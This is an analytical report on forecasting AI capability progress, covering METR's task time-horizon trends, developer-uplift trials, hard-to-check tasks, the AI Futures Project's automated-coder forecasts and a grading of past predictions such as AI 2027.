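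A gain of 17 points can matter more than it appears to. If a piece of work has ten requirements and a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, it meets all ten only 1.3% of the time. At 82%, it does so 14% of the time, ten times as often. Real requirements are not independent, but the calculation shows how usable work can stay rare for a long time, then quickly become common. Epoch AI has already partly automated making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch also dropped that task from the test, so an average across the remaining tasks understates progress.

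### Does AI save people time?

An agent may help a person finish a task sooner even if it can't finish the task itself, but checking the work of an agent that can finish it may take more time than the agent saves. In 2025, METR tested this with 16 experienced open-source developers, who did 246 tasks on projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, a summary of the group's research, reports that AI models from early 2025 made the developers 19% slower. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

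The result is now out of date, since the best time horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. In a February 2026 update, METR estimated that AI reduced working time by about 18% for developers from the first trial and 4% for newly recruited ones, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without it, so the experiment lost some of the tasks where AI helped most.

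The developers' mistaken impressions are a reason to be cautious about surveys. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%. Behavior is better evidence than survey answers. OpenAI says its researchers have been posting fewer questions in a main internal channel for technical help, and that one team stopped holding its help sessions. This suggests that agents save time on troubleshooting, but it doesn't show how much they speed up research as a whole. OpenAI expects the tasks that AI does worst to take up more of researchers' effort and become the new bottlenecks.

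### Are hard-to-check tasks improving too?

METR's November update included tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI. Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, and that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, by contrast, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people they tested.

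Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These ratings are consistent with the verdict on usefulness only if a design can pass METR's bar and still not be worth using. They show improvement, but a forecaster can't calculate a doubling time from two verbal ratings, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

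Benjamin Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that critics confuse being worse at a task with improving slowly at it. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on hard-to-check tasks and is improving rapidly at nearly all of them. One example is a Redwood Research benchmark in which experts and models each score over a thousand arguments in decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. This is good evidence that models are getting better at assessing arguments, but the benchmark doesn't test whether they can come up with new ones.

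Todd also cites TasteVal, a test of "research taste" in which a model designs experiments to improve a result, such as how well another model performs after fine-tuning. A model with better taste gets the same result with less compute. Todd notes that performance started to improve faster around the beginning of 2026. But each task gives the model a goal with a numerical score, so the test doesn't measure whether the model can choose a question worth asking.

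In law, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks on a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. Todd adds that spending on AI for legal work roughly tripled during the year, which suggests that firms see some value in it. The evidence from finance is weaker because it comes largely from the impressions of the hedge fund manager Ken Griffin, and METR's trial showed that such impressions can be very wrong. Griffin called AI's output mostly "garbage" in January, but four months later he described agents doing weeks or months of expert work in hours or days.

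Todd's figures on books reflect cost more than quality. About 20% of books in 2026 were more than a quarter AI-generated, and they brought in about 10% of revenue. If both figures cover the same market, these books earned on average less than half as much as other books. Readers in a *New York Times* quiz preferred AI-written text to text by famous authors more than half the time, but a preference between passages is weak evidence that a model can sustain a novel.

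A more general problem with this evidence is that every trend on a chart comes from a task somebody found a way to score. Todd replies that some tasks are just harder to check than others, and that standard training methods still work on the harder ones, only more slowly. Todd also argues that skills learned on easy-to-check tasks carry over to others, but accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. The delay could be long for some work. If checking an answer takes a minute, a company can run over a thousand rounds of training and checking in a day, but if it takes three months to find out whether a research direction was any good, the company gets four rounds a year.

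In interviews reported by The Rundown AI, OpenAI's researchers criticised agents' research judgement and said that people had come up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed. But for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that the company's coding agent had helped to produce key insights about pretraining.

Todd and Naam disagree less about the present than their titles suggest. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months of progress at METR's latest rate, which is close to Todd's "couple of years". Their forecasts differ because of the growth rate. If the horizon in actual work doubles every 5 months, as OpenAI's data suggest at 50% reliability, it will take about two years to grow 33-fold. If it doubles every 19 months, as the same data suggest at 80% reliability, it would take almost eight years. Changing a single success rate by four percentage points is enough to move the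 estimate from one of these figures to the other.

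## How far can the trends be extended, and how have past forecasts done?

METR's time horizon must double 2.6 times (log₂(167/27)) to grow from 27 hours to 167 hours, a working month. If it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the latest rate that Kinniment and colleagues report, this will take 9.5 months, until about September 2027. At the older rate of one doubling every 7 months, it will take 18 months, until about June 2028.

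A forecast also depends on the horizon it starts from. With a slope of 0.7 per doubling, METR's 80% horizon is two doublings shorter than its 50% horizon, so starting from it adds about seven months at the latest rate. In OpenAI's internal data, the 50% horizon was 2 hours 13 minutes in October and was doubling every five months. A forecaster who started there would need 6.2 doublings to reach a horizon of one working month and would not expect that until spring 2029.

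### Three curves with nearly the same past

All these dates assume that growth stays exponential. The table compares three invented curves that pass through 27 hours in November 2026. The exponential curve doubles every 3.6 months. On the faster-than-exponential curve, the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The third curve is S-shaped and levels off at 200 hours.

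| | Exponential | Faster than exponential | Levelling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year ago | 2.7 hours | 4.1 hours | 3.0 hours |
| Six months ago | 8.5 hours | 9.8 hours | 9.4 hours |
| Now | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| In six months | 86 hours | 90 hours | 66 hours |
| In one year | 272 hours | 389 hours | 122 hours |
| In two years | 2,700 hours | 37,000 hours | 188 hours |

A year ago, the curves were less than an hour and a half apart. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model it had measured at the time, spanned more than 18 hours, which was too wide to distinguish between the curves. Two years from now, the highest curve is about 200 times the lowest.

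The faster-than-exponential curve soon leaves any meaningful range. The time it needs for *n* more doublings is

3.6 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) = 36 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

This stays below 36 for any *n*, so the horizon becomes infinite within three years. But the two growing curves reach 167 hours, a working month, within a month of each other, so the choice between them hardly matters for that milestone. The S-shaped curve takes 18 months to reach it, and would never do so if its ceiling were below 167 hours.

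METR uses an exponential because it fit the results of models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowing. It also warns that small differences in early data can give such a curve very different ceilings. In one example, raising the ceiling from 200 hours to 2,000 changes the curve's value a year ago by only 20 minutes.

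Older models help rule out some curves. When extended back to GPT-4's release in March 2023, the exponential in the table gives a horizon of about 20 seconds and the faster-than-exponential curve gives about 8 minutes, while METR measured roughly 4 minutes. But a line that bends once, in 2024, also fits that history, and it implies no further acceleration. Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves similarly ruled out a constant pace since 2023 but did not identify one kind of acceleration.

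### Would an AI that can do any human task have an infinite horizon?

There is an argument that growth in time horizons must become faster than exponential at some point. If an AI could do every task that people can do, however long, with at least a 50% chance of success, its time horizon would be infinite, because there would be no task length at which it started to fail more often than it succeeded. An exponential curve is finite at every date, so if such an AI ever arrives, the horizon must have outgrown the exponential before then.

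Kwa, writing for METR, calls this a good argument, but it doesn't show that such an AI will arrive, or when growth will become faster than exponential. Horizons could grow exponentially up to a thousand hours and rise faster than that only in the last few months before it arrives. An AI that matched people might also have a limited horizon. If people fail at most ten-year projects, an equally reliable AI would too, so its 50% horizon would be under ten years.

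Cotra gives a more concrete reason to expect the trend to bend, which is that longer tasks tend to be easier to split up. Nobody can usefully split an hour of debugging among several people, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long software project splits fairly well, and teams nearly always divide work that would take one person years. If most long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size, with some copies assigning the work and others doing it.

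Cotra doubts that dividing long projects among AI agents will fully work. Splitting a six-month project into parts that workers can complete without seeing the whole might itself take two months. But AI agents are cheap to run and can keep at tedious work, so they could do far more planning and record-keeping than human teams usually do.

The same reasoning makes very long horizons hard to define. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because different people could solve them at the same time. If most year-long projects can also be divided this way, few year-long tasks will be left to test. Kwa adds that METR's tasks are self-contained, while most months-long human work involves other people, so it is unclear whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a person's job alone or only with regular feedback from a manager. Tom Cunningham of METR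 has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would take, which would avoid counting easily divided work as hard.

### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has a model that uses such assumptions to forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive. This is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The original version of the model assumed that an automated coder would need a certain time horizon, and estimated how much effective compute an AI would need to reach it.

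One parameter, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the horizon is than the last. At a value of 1, every doubling takes the same proportional increase in effective compute. Below 1, each takes a smaller increase than the one before, so horizons grow faster than exponentially if effective compute keeps growing at a steady rate. In January 2026, Kwa reported that changing this parameter could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

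A simplified version shows how a small change can do so much. Suppose the 80% horizon is 7 hours now and the next doubling takes 3.6 months. The waiting time depends on the horizon an automated coder needs and on how the doubling time changes:

| Required 80% horizon | Each doubling 10% quicker | No change | Each doubling 10% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working year (2,000 hours) | 21 months | 29 months | 42 months |
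| 3 working years (6,000 hours) | 23 months | 35 months | 55 months |

The required horizon is itself a guess. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that Daniel Kokotajlo cut it from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. He also shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his colleague Eli Lifland shortened his from 5.5 months to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

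METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters instead of 33 to try to avoid the problem. It argues that time horizons are too poorly defined to determine the growth factor precisely, and that estimates of how much AI speeds up people's work would constrain it more tightly.

The AI Futures Project reached a similar view in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to an automated coder. They came to prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so the simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 must therefore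 grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

Methods based on time horizons and on company revenue gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this agreement reassuring, but the same people had chosen the parameters for all three methods. The AI Futures Project concedes that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views, though the forecasters mostly tried not to look at the results while choosing the parameters.

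### The November forecast and its critics

Less than three months later, the project's forecast moved much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is a harder milestone than the automated coder, and is roughly the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave a 50% chance of reaching this milestone before 2029. The group's estimates of the chance that an AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 now range from 35% to 65%.

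The biggest reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculate that if the company's pace has doubled and AI is responsible for about 80% of that, AI alone has sped up progress 1.7-fold. In August, their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. When they kept only the model's simulated futures that matched the new figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher became February 2027. A simpler extrapolation gave July or September 2027, and other methods gave dates up to mid-2028.

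That depends heavily on one estimate, which METR itself considers very uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and notes that small differences in acceleration can change the dates dramatically.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) offers another explanation for part of the speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute used for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that if experimental compute had grown at twice its usual rate, overall progress would have been 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Anthropic would have had good reason to buy more experimental compute, because researchers who work faster can run more experiments.

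Tadepalli also questions how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers. If it made each researcher seven times faster, that could explain most of METR's result, but it would also imply that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI's survey, in which the median answer was to give up 40% of a team, implies a speed-up of only about 1.3-fold. But that estimate is too low for AI's full effect, because OpenAI asked people to compare frontier models with GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful, and so left out the help GPT-5.2 gave.

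Even if AI research is automated soon, progress might not keep accelerating. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects full automation earlier, but has made smaller changes to predictions about what would follow. A roughly twofold speed-up shows that a shortage of compute has not yet cancelled out the benefit of extra research work. A shortage could still do so later, particularly if the best new methods work only at ever larger scales.

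### What could slow the trend?

*METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of companies' compute. The slowdown has not appeared yet, but it could still come in 2027. According to the same post, scaling beyond 2030 at the present pace would cost trillions of dollars, so if very capable AI has not arrived by then, companies may have to rely on slower gains in efficiency.

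Chips and electricity could impose similar limits, since more of one is little use without enough of the other. Slower growth in compute would affect distant forecasts much more than near ones. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon passes a working month in September 2027 and a working year in autumn 2028. If the doubling time became twice as long in January 2028, that would delay only the working-year date, to the middle of 2029.

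*METR Time Horizons* estimates that two years of the faster pace leave models with horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise have had. Models would keep that lead even if growth then returned to the old rate. This is one reason forecasters can expect slower growth and still expect a milestone to arrive earlier than they did in 2024.

### How forecasts of time horizons did

In January 2026, Cotra's central forecast for the end of the year was a 24-hour horizon. In March, after METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra called that forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. METR's November figure was 27 hours.

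Judged by the measured score, the January forecast looks very good and the revision looks far too high. But the revision was about tasks like those METR already had, and Cotra thought METR might be unable to measure horizons that long. METR then wrote new tasks, which may be harder for AI than older tasks of the same length. If they are, 100 hours could still be about right for the older kind of task.

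Cotra's stronger evidence in March came from work agents had already done. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks of over eight hours at least some of the time. Agents had also built a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months, though these projects had unusually exact specifications. This evidence was a better guide to what agents could do on some projects than to the next number METR would publish.

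METR's long-run trend was too slow. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the measure, reported a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. At that rate, the time horizon would have grown from 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to about 8 hours by November 2026, less than a third of the 27 hours METR found. It would not have reached 27 hours until about December 2027. The paper also said that growth might have sped up since 2024. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR had suggested a faster doubling time of three to five months, which would give between 18 and 126 hours by November 2026.

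Kwa defended the paper's forecast in January 2026, when its trend still predicted a time horizon of one working month in 2030. At METR's latest rate, AI would reach that horizon more than two years earlier. The miss concerns only the measured score, since METR had always warned that a horizon of some number of hours does not mean AI can take over all work of that length.

Forecasts have also overestimated the pace of progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having seen reasonably strong arguments that time horizons could reach eight hours by August 2025 if companies scaled up reinforcement learning and larger training runs worked well. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt concluded that progress was somewhat, but not much, faster than usual. Six months later, Opus 4.6 had passed eight hours on METR's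 central estimate.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is easier to grade than most forecasts because it gives numbers for specific dates. But it is a scenario, and not every contributor thought its dates were the most likely. At the time, Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger version of the automated coder, was 2030.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of real AI progress with the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. For example, the scenario had scores on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about a fifth of the predicted pace.

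| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue of $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion by June 2025 | reached in October 2025 |
| Leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months ahead |

Lifland and Kokotajlo put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, averaged across categories. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but 7 of them were about compute, which Lifland and Kokotajlo thought was too many. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the rapid takeoff that it places throughout 2027 would last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

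*Checking in on AI-2027*, an earlier check by an outside reader, found in September 2025 that reality was only about a month behind the scenario, though it covered the predictions that were easiest to verify. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had raised its own estimate to between 70% and 90%. The scenario's worst miss was on how much attention AI gets from the public. Its prediction that China would consolidate its AI companies' work into a national effort had also not come true.

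In November the same group announced that reality was five months ahead of the scenario. That lead referred only to how much AI was speeding up AI research. In August, reality had looked well behind the scenario on that measure. The new figure comes from METR's assessment of one company, so it is not an updated average of all the predictions.

*AI 2027* therefore forecast some real-world quantities, such as revenue, more accurately than it forecast an early benchmark. But revenue does not measure how long a task an agent can finish. Naam finds that the scenario's task horizons are over 100 times as long as those in OpenAI's and Google's internal work.

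### Panels and annual predictions

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews an AI Digest survey that avoided relying on one group's views by asking many forecasters to predict AI progress during 2025. Their forecast for SWE-bench Verified at the end of the year was 88%, above the actual figure of 81%. But they underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half, according to the AI Futures Project.

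This panel overestimated a benchmark score and underestimated AI revenue, so whether its forecasts look too optimistic or too pessimistic depends on which measure an analyst uses. Better benchmark forecasts would not have fixed the revenue error, because people bought more AI than expected even though its scores were lower than expected.

The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with about ten predictions for the coming year, has the longest record of these. It has graded 69 forecasts made between 2018 and 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48% if only full hits count, or 57% if partial hits count as half. These rates are hard to compare with other forecasters' because they depend on how bold the predictions were.

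### How the rules decide who was right

One of those partial grades shows how much a forecast's wording can matter. The State of AI Report correctly predicted that opposition to data centres would become a campaign issue in the United States, but it also predicted that this opposition would affect the 2026 election results. Without that second claim, the forecast would have been graded a full hit.

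How well *AI 2027* predicted time horizons also depends on which version of its forecast is used. In February 2026, METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the model behind the scenario, but at 0.66 times the pace of the line on the originally published graph, which contained an error.

Changing the set of tasks can change whether a past forecast counts as correct. When METR updated its tasks in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214. A forecast that models would reach a three-hour horizon by the end of August 2025 would have counted as wrong until then and as correct afterward, although the model had not changed.

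The type of task matters even more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026, but only for software tasks that are cheap and easy to check and need few new ideas. METR's 27-hour figure can't refute that prediction because it comes from a broader mix of tasks. The same forecast puts the 90% horizon at only hours or days.

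Some forecasts are too vague to grade. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to supply a definition before assigning the prediction a probability of about 6%. It gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction but calls for intermediate ones that people could check.

The extrapolation to a working month needs similar rules. A forecaster would have to specify the task set, the reliability level, whether unreleased models count, and what happens if METR changes its tasks before September 2027. The forecast would then have a clear answer even if the public models METR tests passed 167 hours on the tasks it used in November 2026 but fell short on their replacements.
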